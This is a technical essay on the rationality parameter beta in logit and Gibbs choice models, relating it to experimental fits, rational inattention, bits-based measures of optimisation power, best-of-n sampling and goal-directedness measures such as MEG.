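The fit separates utility from resources by letting the utilities $u_x$ vary only with the puzzle and $\beta$ only with the time limit. If extra time doubles the shift in log-odds away from the default for one pair of answers, it must do the same for every other pair in every puzzle. This restriction is substantial, because five puzzles at three time limits give 105 independent choice frequencies, and once the default is known, the model has only 37 free parameters to fit them.

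Since choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and utility, Ortega and Stocker set $\beta$ to 1 at a reference time of one second, so only ratios between the fitted values are meaningful. $\beta$ rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time limit, so each doubling of the limit added about the same amount to $\beta$. The average divergence between observed and fitted choices was 0.035 bits. When they replaced the default distribution with a uniform one, which gives the plain logit rule, the divergence rose to 0.050 bits.

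When time was short, people fell back on habitual answers, such as the common puzzle's solution and the all-black and all-white settings, as the model predicts. But the comparison with the plain logit rule favours the model with a default, because Ortega and Stocker estimated that default from the same test choices, pooled over puzzles and time limits. Three time limits are also too few to tell a logarithmic curve from others that flatten out.

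The fitted utilities include whatever people had learned in training, so they do not measure what people wanted, which was presumably to solve each puzzle. For the colour-swapped puzzle, the utilities were nearly flat because people had not learned its answer. If an analyst had instead assigned a utility of 1 to the solution and 0 to everything else, the same ignorance would have appeared as a lower $\beta$ for that puzzle. The fit therefore separates the effects of the puzzle from the effects of time.

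Telling the four familiar puzzles apart takes only 1.8 bits, whereas specifying an arbitrary puzzle of this type takes 72. Ortega and Stocker therefore think people learned to recognise visual features that identified the solution. In that case, the increase in $\beta$ with extra time mainly reflects how quickly people recognise a pattern and recall its answer, and the same increase may not occur when people work out an unfamiliar problem.

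### A parameter that depends on the deadline

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2022), in *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery*, asked which patterns of choice would justify such a model. In their version, the probability of choosing $x$ with $t$ seconds to decide is

$$p_t(x) \;\propto\; e^{\alpha(x)}\,e^{u(x)/\lambda(t)}$$

This is a Gibbs distribution with $\beta(t) = 1/\lambda(t)$ and a default proportional to $e^{\alpha(x)}$. The bias $\alpha$ reflects what a person can see at a glance, such as the price and brand of a food. Utility also reflects things that take time to learn, such as the food's ingredients.

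Choices fit this formula if they obey Luce's axiom at every deadline and satisfy a consistency condition between deadlines. This condition concerns how far the log-odds for each pair of options have shifted from their value at zero seconds. If the shift is larger for one pair than for another at one deadline, it must be larger at every deadline.

The 2021 working-paper version shows how to recover the parameters from these shifts. Suppose a shopper with no time to look picks snack A over snack B with odds of 1 to 2. With one second the odds are 2 to 1, four times the no-time odds, and with four seconds they are 8 to 1, 16 times the no-time odds. The logarithm of 16 is twice the logarithm of 4, so $\beta$ is twice as high at four seconds as at one. If one second doubles the no-time odds between two other snacks, the model predicts that four seconds will quadruple them.

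These conditions do not require $\beta$ to rise with time. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues add that requirement as a separate axiom, under which a longer deadline never makes mistakes more likely. The working paper notes evidence that overly long deadlines can make choices worse by allowing procrastination, distraction and fatigue.

They also describe a mental process that approximately produces the formula. The person compares two options at a time, accumulating noisy evidence until it favours one of them by a threshold amount. The person then compares the winner with another option, and takes the current winner when time runs out. If each comparison starts without bias, its outcome probabilities follow the logit rule, with $\beta$ equal to the evidence threshold. As the number of comparisons grows, the probabilities of the final choice approach the logit rule for the whole menu, with the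 same $\beta$.

In this process $\beta$ measures caution. Giving the person more time without raising the threshold brings choices closer to the logit rule, but does not increase the $\beta$ they converge to. A higher threshold makes each comparison slower. The average time is at most half the square of the threshold, and it approaches this limit when the options are nearly equal. Doubling $\beta$ can therefore make such comparisons take four times as long.

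### When the agent also chooses its default

So far the default has been fixed, but an agent that pays for information has reason to choose its default carefully. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider an agent that is unsure what its options are worth. Before choosing, it can ask any questions it likes, at a cost of $\lambda$ per unit of expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. If the true payoffs are $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the best strategy chooses option $i$ with probability

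$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\,e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

Here $1/\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. The default $P_i^0$ is how often the agent chooses option $i$ on average over all the situations it might face, and it is part of the solution. Ortega and Stocker used an empirical counterpart, the pooled answers, as their default.

Suppose a diner can go to a familiar restaurant worth 0.6 or a new one that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and can read reviews at a cost. Solving for the best strategy gives these probabilities of trying the new restaurant:

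| β = 1/λ | On average (the default) | If it is good | If it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9% | 13% | 5% |
| 2 | 31% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 | 45% | 86% | 4% |
| infinite | 50% | 100% | 0% |

At $\beta = 0.8$, reading reviews takes more effort than it is worth, so the diner always goes to the familiar restaurant. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) describes such behaviour as forming a "consideration set", since the agent never chooses options with a default probability of zero.

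An analyst who assumed a uniform default would misread these choices. At $\beta = 1$ the plain logit rule predicts that the diner tries a good new restaurant 60% of the time, rather than 13%. But the analyst could still recover $\beta$ by comparing the good and bad cases, because the odds of trying the new restaurant are $e^\beta$ times as high when it is good as when it is bad, whatever the default.

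The agent's choice of default also resolves the red-bus/blue-bus problem. If the agent knows in advance that two options have the same payoff, adding the duplicate doesn't change how often it chooses that kind of option. When all the options look alike beforehand, the default is uniform and the choice rule reduces to plain logit. Matějka and McKay show that adding an option can make an existing one more popular, for instance by making it worthwhile to gather information about both. This can't happen in any model where people maximise utility plus random noise.

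*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets the price of information, $\lambda$, vary with the circumstances of the choice, because clearly organised information takes less effort to understand. A better-designed menu could then raise a diner's $\beta$ without any change in the diner.

### A bonus instead of a cost

The same choice probabilities can also arise when there is no cost of processing information. Pitis combines Luce's axiom and the requirement that better options are more likely with assumptions about how much a menu of options is worth. The crucial one is that an option's probability depends only on how much the menu's value falls when that option disappears. With at least three options, these axioms imply the logit rule and a menu value of

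$$V = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_x e^{\beta u(x)}$$

which equals the average utility plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy of the choices. For options worth 0, 1 and 2 at $\beta = 1$, this value is 2.41, more than the best option alone is worth. Removing the best option lowers it by 1.09, and the probability of choosing that option is $1 - e^{-1.09}$, or about 0.67, as the logit rule requires.

Pitis interprets the entropy term as the value of being able to choose, compared with having the outcome imposed. Ortega and Braun's formula values the same menu at 1.31. The two values differ by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log 3$, which does not depend on the choice probabilities, so both objectives lead to the same behaviour. As $\beta$ approaches zero, Ortega and Braun's value falls to the default average, while Pitis's grows without limit. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether the agent is penalised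 for processing information or values having options.

Pitis also proves that, in decisions with several steps, an agent's average return never falls as $\beta$ rises if the agent discounts future rewards. But the axioms do not explain why having a choice is valuable, and, like Luce's axioms, they do not determine $\beta$.

### Price or budget

If utility has a fixed unit and the agent trades it against KL divergence, then $1/\beta$ is an exchange rate, the term Ortega and colleagues use for what $\beta$ sets. This rate doesn't measure how many resources the agent uses. For example, an agent choosing among equally good options gains nothing by processing information, so it does no processing even if its $\beta$ is enormous.

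Changing the stakes can distinguish an agent that faces a fixed price per bit of information from one that has a fixed limit on how many bits it can use. If the utilities in the three-option example double, an agent whose price corresponds to $\beta = 1$ uses 0.95 bits instead of 0.38, and picks the best option 87% of the time instead of 67%. An agent limited to 0.38 bits makes the same choices as before, so an analyst would find that its $\beta$ had halved. The Gibbs distribution describes both agents, because it also maximises average utility under a limit on the divergence, but $\beta$ is a stable property only of the agent that faces a fixed price.

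$\beta$ fell when the matching-pennies payoffs quadrupled, which is closer to what a fixed budget predicts. This is weak evidence, though, because the estimates were unstable and the players were risk-averse.

The puzzle experiment shows that $\beta$ can track time when the task stays the same, but the relationship between the two varies. In the puzzles, $\beta$ rose with the logarithm of time. In the evidence-gathering process, the time for close comparisons grows with the square of $\beta$. In rejection sampling, an agent with $\beta = 10$ might need 19 draws or more than 20,000, depending on how common good options are. Inferring how much time or computation an agent used from its $\beta$ would therefore require first measuring the relationship for that particular task.

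## Optimisation measured in bits and its relation to the parameter

Thinking time and computation are inputs to a decision. One can also measure the output, which is how much better the result is than it would have been without optimisation. Several people on the online forum LessWrong have looked for a way to measure this in bits, hoping for a unit that means the same thing in every task. $\beta$ can't be that measure, because its value depends on the unit of utility. But it is closely related to one of the proposals, and the relationship clarifies what $\beta$ measures.

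### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), needs only a ranking of outcomes and a default distribution. Add up the default probabilities of all the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then take minus the logarithm:

$$\text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y:\,u(y)\,\ge\,u(x)} q(y)$$

With eight equally likely outcomes, the best one counts as 3 bits of optimisation, the second-best as 2 bits and the worst as 0. A result that random choice would equal or beat one time in a million counts as about 20 bits. Yudkowsky interprets the number of bits as how surprised someone would be by such a good outcome if they believed no optimiser was at work. If an agent's results vary, one can average the bits over them.

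The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't depend on the unit of utility, but it also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An agent that always gets the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. An agent that gets the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time scores 0.79 bits, although its average utility is 2 instead of 3. Random choice also gets a positive score, averaging 1.09 bits with eight equally likely outcomes, even though it involves no optimisation.

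Stuart Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that bits measure how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. If an AI's solution takes ten thousand more bits to find than a human's but is barely better, Armstrong sees no reason to fear that AI. One commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to get nearly all the value, and another hundred bits can't add much.

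Another commenter pointed out that the bits don't measure computational difficulty either. Finding the number that gives a certain total when added to another number takes one subtraction, while finding values that make a complicated logical formula true may take an enormous search. Yet a random guess can have the same chance of success in both problems, so both solutions get the same number of bits. Yudkowsky's measure captures how rare outcomes this good are under the default.

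### Utility as code length

John Wentworth brought utilities back in with *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). In information theory, the best code for a set of outcomes uses $-\log_2 m(x)$ bits for an outcome with probability $m(x)$, so likely outcomes get short codes. Wentworth uses the softmax formula to turn utilities into probabilities, which gives good outcomes short codes. In base 2, with a free positive constant $\alpha$, the formulas are

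$$m(x) = \frac{2^{\alpha u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{\alpha u(y)}}, \qquad -\log_2 m(x) = \log_2 \sum_y 2^{\alpha u(y)} \;-\; \alpha\,u(x)$$

For options worth 0, 1 and 2 and $\alpha = 1$, the code lengths are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. An agent that maximises average utility therefore also minimises the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome. Wentworth describes such an agent as trying to make the world look like the model $m$.

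In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel object that these bits are just rescaled utility. The first term of the code length is the same for every outcome, so each extra unit of utility shortens the code by exactly $\alpha$ bits. With $\alpha = 2$, the code lengths become 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits, and the same improvement shortens the code by twice as many bits as it does with $\alpha = 1$.

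The objection is correct, but Wentworth was offering a new interpretation of utility maximisation and acknowledges that $\alpha$ can take any positive value. In the softmax formula, $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$ in the logit rule. A commenter on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post suggested that real systems probably choose by something like softmax, which would make the scale of utility meaningful. The reply was to ask where the scale parameter would come from. Wentworth's construction can't provide the answer, because it uses no information about how an agent behaves.

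### Six requirements and what they imply

In *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel list six formal requirements for a measure that takes the default distribution $q$, the distribution $p$ that the agent achieves and the utility function $u$:

1. Continuity: small changes in $p$, $q$ or $u$ never make the measure jump.
2. Scale invariance: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
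3. Shift invariance: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
4. Zero: the measure is zero if average utility is the same under $p$ as under $q$.
5. Monotonicity: higher average utility always gives a higher value.
6. Linearity: an agent that tosses a coin to decide between two ways of behaving scores halfway between them.

Yudkowsky's measure fails continuity, zero and monotonicity. A proposal based on Alex Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) divides the gain in average utility by the size of the default average, and fails shift invariance. When the options are worth 0, 1 and 2, a logit chooser with $\beta = 1$ improves on the default by 58%. Adding 10 to the value of each option reduces the improvement to 5%, although the chooser behaves the same way.

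A measure satisfies all six requirements only if it is average utility on some scale that puts the default average at zero. Linearity makes the measure an average of scores for the individual outcomes, and monotonicity makes those scores rank all gambles as utility does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that two scales that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and unit, so the scores are utilities. The fourth requirement then fixes the zero point.

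One measure of this kind is the gain in average utility divided by the utility difference between two chosen outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel find it uninteresting, so it fails their seventh, informal requirement that the measure be "interesting and not weird". They wanted a measure that would give new insights, as Claude Shannon's measure of information did, rather than one that just renames average utility. They call the result only moderately strong evidence that no measure satisfies all seven requirements, because a cleverly chosen unit might still produce an interesting one.

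A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed measuring gains in utility in units of the standard deviation of utility under the default. On this measure, the logit chooser with $\beta = 1$ scores 0.70 standard deviations. This is a sensible way to report a gain, though it is undefined if all options are equally good.

The "not weird" condition came from a failed attempt to add utilities to Yudkowsky's measure. That version counted utility from the worst outcome and based the score on the share of default utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, getting the best one scores 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that can never happen changes the score to 1.58 bits, although an impossible outcome shouldn't affect a measure of what an agent achieved. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that such an addition can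 make the score arbitrarily low, but by their formula it rises towards Yudkowsky's score.

### The smallest change that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up linearity. Garrabrant's measure starts from how much the agent changes the world, for better or worse, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use KL divergence to measure that change. The amount of optimisation is the smallest change that would achieve at least the same average utility.

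Suppose an agent always picks the middle of three options worth 0, 1 and 2. Its choices diverge from uniform choice by 1.58 bits, as much as those of an agent that always picks the best. But its average utility is 1, which uniform choice also achieves with no disturbance, so its score is zero. If an agent does worse than the default, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance that would restore the default's average utility.

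KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel put the default first and minimise $D(q\,\|\,p')$ over all distributions $p'$ that do at least as well as the agent. On this measure, the logit chooser with $\beta = 1$ scores 0.42 bits. An agent that always picks the best option scores infinity, because the divergence is infinite whenever $p'$ gives zero probability to an option that has positive probability under the default.

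That version also fails the test about imaginary outcomes. Adding an option worth 1,000 with a default probability of zero lowers the logit chooser's score from 0.42 bits to less than 0.001, because moving just 0.06% of the probability to that option would raise average utility as much as the chooser did. With the order reversed, as $D(p'\,\|\,q)$, the divergence is infinite for any $p'$ that uses an option the default rules out, so adding the imaginary option changes nothing.

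Ortega and Braun's information cost also uses the reversed order. This order makes the score discontinuous in one special case. If an agent always picks the best of the three options and the middle one improves until it is exactly as good, the score drops suddenly from 1.58 bits to 0.58. That seems acceptable, since the reversed version is directly related to $\beta$.

### Why the minimiser is a Gibbs distribution

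Write $p_\beta$ for the Gibbs distribution with parameter $\beta \ge 0$, and choose $\beta$ so that its average utility equals the agent's. Rearranging the two expressions for Ortega and Braun's objective $F$ gives the divergence of $p_\beta$ from the default in nats:

$$D(p_\beta\,\|\,q) = \beta\,E_{p_\beta}[u] - \ln Z(\beta)$$

For any other distribution $p$, it gives

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = D(p\,\|\,p_\beta) + \beta\,E_p[u] - \ln Z(\beta)$$

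If $p$ has at least as much average utility as $p_\beta$, the last two terms add up to at least $D(p_\beta\,\|\,q)$. The remaining term, $D(p\,\|\,p_\beta)$, is never negative and is zero only if $p = p_\beta$. So no distribution with the same average utility as the Gibbs distribution $p_\beta$ has a smaller divergence from $q$.

When the two averages match, $D(p\,\|\,p_\beta)$ equals the agent's wasted disturbance. For the agent that always picks the middle option, $\beta$ is 0 and all 1.58 bits of its disturbance are wasted. If the default is uniform, an agent that follows the logit rule wastes nothing, and its optimisation strength by Garrabrant's measure equals its divergence from the default.

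The argument requires a Gibbs distribution with the right average utility. Such a distribution always exists when there are finitely many options and that average lies between the default's average and the maximum, but it may not exist when utilities are heavy-tailed.

### The cost of one more unit of utility

As $\beta$ rises, average utility and divergence rise together. Recall that the slope of $\ln Z(\beta)$ is average utility, whose own slope is the variance of utility:

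$$\frac{dE[u]}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Differentiating the formula for the divergence gives three terms, two of which cancel:

$$\frac{dD}{d\beta} = E[u] + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(u) - E[u] = \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Dividing the second slope by the first leaves

$$\frac{dD}{dE[u]} = \beta$$

$\beta$ is the rate at which the divergence, in nats, increases with average utility. In the derivation that penalises information, $1/\beta$ is the inverse rate, in utility per nat. The divergence is the total number of nats needed for all the improvement so far and, unlike $\beta$, does not depend on the unit of utility. Raising the three-option chooser's average utility by 0.01 takes about 0.01 nats at $\beta = 1$ and about 0.03 nats at $\beta = 3$.

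Each further gain in average utility takes more bits than the last, which is also why Garrabrant's measure can't be linear. An agent that always picks the best of the three options scores 1.58 bits, and one that picks at random scores 0. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which of the two to imitate has an average utility of 1.5, half of the possible improvement over random choice. A linear measure would give it 0.79 bits, but the Gibbs distribution with the same average diverges from the default by only 0.28 bits. The first half of the improvement takes few bits because it only requires a moderate shift of probability from bad options to good ones. The second half takes more because it requires eliminating the bad options completely, which happens only as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

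### Normally distributed utility

The formulas become especially simple if utility follows a bell curve under the default, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Reweighting a normal distribution by $e^{\beta u}$ moves it to the right without changing its shape. The variance is therefore always $\sigma^2$, and adding up the slopes from zero to $\beta$ gives

$$\text{gain in average utility} = \beta\sigma^2, \qquad D = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\sigma^2$$

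Eliminating $\beta$ gives a gain of $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$, with $D$ in nats. Ten bits (6.93 nats) therefore produce a gain of about 3.7 standard deviations, at a $\beta$ of $3.7/\sigma$. Doubling the gain takes four times as many bits, so a gain of 7.4 standard deviations requires 40 bits.

Two agents can have the same $\beta$ and very different divergences. Suppose two recruiters choose applicants by a test score, each with a $\beta$ of 1 per point. Scores are normally distributed in both applicant pools, with a standard deviation of 1 point for the first recruiter and 3 points for the second. The first recruiter's hires score 1 point higher on average than random hires would, with a divergence of 0.5 nats, or 0.7 bits. The second's score 9 points higher, with a divergence of 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits. For both, a small further gain would increase the divergence at a rate of 1 nat per point. The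 two recruiters respond equally strongly to a given difference in score, but the second's applicants vary more.

The divergence therefore depends on both the agent and the task. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two identical agents, one with an easy task and one with an impossible task, and asked whether a measure should rate them equally. The divergence would rate them differently, because the agent with the impossible task can't improve on the default. $\beta$ might be the same for both, but only if they have a common unit of utility, which two agents with different goals don't have.

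Comparing an agent's $\beta$ across tasks can reveal wasted divergence. Suppose a recruiter fills two jobs from separate pools, both with a standard deviation of 1 point, using a $\beta$ of 1 for one job and 3 for the other. The gains are 1 and 3 points, and the divergences are 0.5 and 4.5 nats. With a $\beta$ of 2 for both jobs, the total gain would still be 4 points, but the total divergence would be 4 nats instead of 5. Total divergence is lowest for a given total gain when a small further gain would require the same extra divergence in either task. An agent that cares only about the total gain, and trades it off against divergence at the same rate in both tasks, would therefore have the same $\beta$ in both.

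Garrabrant's measure therefore gives the two jobs 4 nats together, but 0.5 and 4.5 nats separately. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider sequences of optimisation the most interesting direction for further work, since Shannon required the information in independent events to add up. Garrabrant's measure adds up for independent tasks only if $\beta$ is the same in each.

### Taking the best of many draws

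Keeping the best of $n$ draws from the default, the search that Ortega and Braun likened to a Gibbs distribution, is also a common way to improve the answers of language models. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) both study the divergence of this procedure from the default, which is at most

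$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

nats. The divergence equals this limit if options vary continuously, but it can be much smaller if there are few of them. With only three equally likely options, it can't exceed 1.58 bits however many draws the agent makes.

With $n = 1{,}024$ and normally distributed utility, the average gain is about 3.2 standard deviations and the divergence is 8.6 bits. It isn't 10 bits, as one might expect from $\log_2 1{,}024$, because the best of 1,024 draws is not always in the top 1,024th of the default distribution. A Gibbs distribution with the same 8.6 bits would gain 3.4 standard deviations. The measures give the following values for the best of 1,024 draws:

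| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over results | 10.8 |
| Divergence from the default | 8.6 |
| Smallest divergence with the same average utility | 7.6 |

Yudkowsky's figure is the highest partly because even a single random draw scores 1.4 bits on average under his measure. The other two figures differ by about one bit, which is the part of the departure from the default that doesn't raise expected utility. If the default were the first argument of the divergence, the result would be 1,466 bits, because the procedure almost never returns the mediocre options that make up most of the default.

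The waste can become negligible when an option consists of many parts. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the per-symbol divergence of the best of $n$ long texts from a Gibbs distribution when $n$ grows exponentially with text length. By its formula, this divergence tends to zero if $\beta$ is chosen so that both distributions are equally far from the default. Counting draws, measuring divergence from the default and fitting $\beta$ are then nearly equivalent descriptions of the same behaviour, though they still differ noticeably for a single choice with 1,024 draws.

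### The choice of default

All of these measures compare the agent with a default, and the result can depend heavily on which default the analyst chooses. For example, the agent with a divergence of 10 bits does 3.7 standard deviations better than its default. If the analyst instead chooses a default that is one standard deviation better, the gain falls to 2.7 standard deviations, the divergence falls to 5.4 bits and $\beta$ falls by about a quarter, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

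In 2012, Altair asked what it means for an optimiser to be absent. It could mean that its matter is gone, that its matter is present but inactive, or that the optimiser never existed. A commenter suggested replacing the optimiser's output with random noise. For an AI that acts only through a network cable, the default outcome would be the average result of all possible signals. This separates skill from physical power, so a paralysed person wouldn't count as a worse optimiser just because no signal from the brain can raise an arm.

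Altair answered that forest fires and natural selection have no clear output to randomise, and that random output can be very destructive. A car with random signals to its pedals and steering wheel will hit something, whereas a car with no driver stays still. The commenter thought that a crash is what one should expect from zero intelligence at the controls. Random signals are the right comparison for judging how well a driver uses the controls, but the parked car is better for judging what difference it makes to have a driver at all.

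A more basic complaint, from the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is that probabilities describe an observer's knowledge. Someone who knew exactly what an optimiser would do wouldn't be surprised by the result, so it seems the optimisation should vanish.

The reply gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would be tidy without the robot with probability 1/2,048, the robot provides 11 bits of optimisation. Learning more about the robot doesn't change that number, because it depends on what would happen without the robot. An observer who becomes more confident that the room would otherwise stay untidy will assign the robot more bits. One could estimate the probability of a tidy room without the robot by preparing the same messy room many times and leaving the robot out.

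This answers the complaint for robots and rooms, where the optimiser is easy to remove, but it is less convincing for systems that have no separate part doing the optimising. Altair's example in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) is a set of space probes that land on a foggy planet and roll to the bottoms of craters. Their final positions would surprise someone who expects a smooth planet, but not someone who knows about the craters. Altair accepts that the measure depends on what one wants to compare against. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) introduces a separate measure, counterfactual optimisation, for systems that would move up the ranking anyway.

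Yudkowsky had noticed a related problem in how people judge machines. People include whatever they find obvious in the default, so a solution that any human would see at once seems to need no optimisation, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. Yudkowsky thinks this is one reason people say that AI has made no progress. The starting point also matters for the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers may think they did its optimisation once, when they wrote the program, but the program has to search for good moves again in every game.

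### Whether only useful change should count

A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* questioned the requirement that optimisation follow average utility. Suppose someone who wants to maximise their income can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. By the fourth and fifth requirements, the robbery involves less optimisation, even though it is much harder to do.

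One reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. If somebody neither enjoys robbing people nor makes much money from it, their ability to do so isn't very impressive as a way of pursuing their goals. The reply also suggested that a desirable outcome is evidence that a person had many options, because people try to get good outcomes but don't seek difficult ones for their own sake.

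The agent's actual divergence from the default measures how unusual its behaviour is, and would be large for the robber. The smallest divergence that achieves the same average utility measures how much of that was needed to achieve it. Neither measures the skill or effort a robbery takes, since an act can be rare simply because few people want to do it.

### Rankings or utilities

By 2023, Altair had come to think that optimisation has nothing to do with utility functions. On this view, a system optimises if its state moves up some ranking over time, as natural selection and a ball rolling downhill both do. An agent needs utilities only because it has to choose between gambles. For example, to compare a 70% chance of a good outcome with a 60% chance of a better one, it has to know how much better the second outcome is.

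If this is right, $\beta$ isn't a general measure of optimisation, because it multiplies utility differences and a ranking contains none. Yudkowsky's measure doesn't satisfy the requirements about average utility, but that wouldn't be a defect, because those requirements concern agents.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) replies that rankings aren't enough once chance is involved. Suppose one agent gets the best outcome half the time and the third-best half the time, while another gets the second-best 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. The ranking alone can't determine which agent optimises more. *Order-theoretic optimization* defends a definition based on rankings, which show whether a system is moving up the ranking, but it concedes that comparing how strongly two systems optimise usually requires a probability measure or a utility function.

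Adding a default distribution makes it possible to compare the two agents in bits. If there are eight equally likely outcomes, the first agent averages 2.2 bits and the second 2.0. But averaging bits treats them as utilities, so the choice of default implicitly determines how much each outcome is worth. Here it makes the best outcome worth exactly one more than the second-best. If the second-best outcome is almost as good as the best and the third-best is worthless, the second agent does far better, despite its lower average.

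One could instead infer utilities from what a system usually does. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* wondered whether a utility function could be defined from how often a ball gets stuck in different holes, for example twice as often in a large hole as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. The commenter recognised that measuring the ball's optimisation against utilities derived from its own behaviour would be somewhat circular. For $\beta$ it would be completely circular, as with the utilities in Luce's theorem, because every system would follow the Gibbs distribution perfectly with $\beta = 1$.

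## Goal-directedness measured by how well the rule predicts behaviour

Inferring utilities from behaviour is circular if every choice can have a utility of its own. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by assuming that a single reward function, which assigns a number to each step of an activity, explains what an agent does in many situations. Researchers infer the function from some of the agent's actions and can then check whether it predicts others.

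The inference needs an assumption about how rewards turn into actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists the logit rule, under the name Boltzmann rationality, among the most common such assumptions. In state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward it would expect if it took $a$ and then acted perfectly, with later rewards counting for less. The rule is odd because the agent makes mistakes but rates its options as if it will make none later.

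### Why behaviour reveals only a product

Suppose a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so under the logit rule $\beta$ times the utility gap between getting the cheese and missing it is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If the utilities are +1 and −1, the gap is 2 and $\beta$ is 0.69. If the gap is 20, $\beta$ is 0.069. We therefore can't tell from the 80% alone whether the mouse badly wants the cheese but chooses carelessly, or barely wants it but chooses carefully.

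Watching the mouse in longer tasks doesn't help, because doubling every reward doubles every $Q^*$, and halving $\beta$ cancels the change. Even if $\beta$ is known, the rewards remain partly ambiguous. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the choice probabilities contain the same information as the differences in $Q^*$ between actions in the same state. It follows from this and a theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that two kinds of change to the rewards don't affect the choice probabilities. One adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

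Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how to remove most of this ambiguity for agents that get a bonus for random behaviour. Observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future, determines its rewards up to a constant. This requires knowing the size of the bonus, because multiplying it and all the rewards by the same number leaves behaviour unchanged.

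Researchers therefore fix either $\beta$ or the scale of utility. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets $\beta$ to 1 in its main analysis. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) instead estimates $\beta$, after constraining the absolute values of the weights on money, equality and the environment to sum to one. Other quantities can still be hard to estimate once the scale is fixed. In the simulations of *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, choices under uncertainty determined the rationality parameter precisely but gave little information about the agent's beliefs and utilities, because changes in one could offset changes in the other.

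### Fixing the utility and fitting the parameter

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well a given utility function predicts an agent's behaviour. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that people are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what it does.

Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For each average utility that an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, where a policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. This covers every level of competence without assuming anything else about the agent. For a single decision, these policies are the logit policies $\pi_\beta$, with $\beta$ running from minus infinity to infinity. MEG is the advantage of the best-fitting one over a random guess:

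$$\text{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_\beta \; E_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

The average is over the actions $a$ that the agent's own policy $\pi$ produces, and $n$ is the number of available actions.

For the mouse that approaches the cheese 80% of the time, with utilities of +1 and −1, the predictions at different values of $\beta$ are:

| β | Predicted chance of approaching | Average log-probability of the mouse's actions | Gain over a random guess |
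|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | −0.51 | 0.18 |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 80% | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 88% | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 98% | −0.82 | −0.13 |

The best fit is at $\beta = \ln 2$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. A $\beta$ of 2 predicts worse than a coin toss, because it assigns a probability near zero to the mouse's frequent mistakes. If the mouse always approached the cheese, the fit would keep improving as $\beta$ grew, and MEG would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

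MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. Ten runs by the 80% mouse give about 1.9 nats, so the observed actions are typically about seven times as probable under the fitted model as under random choice.
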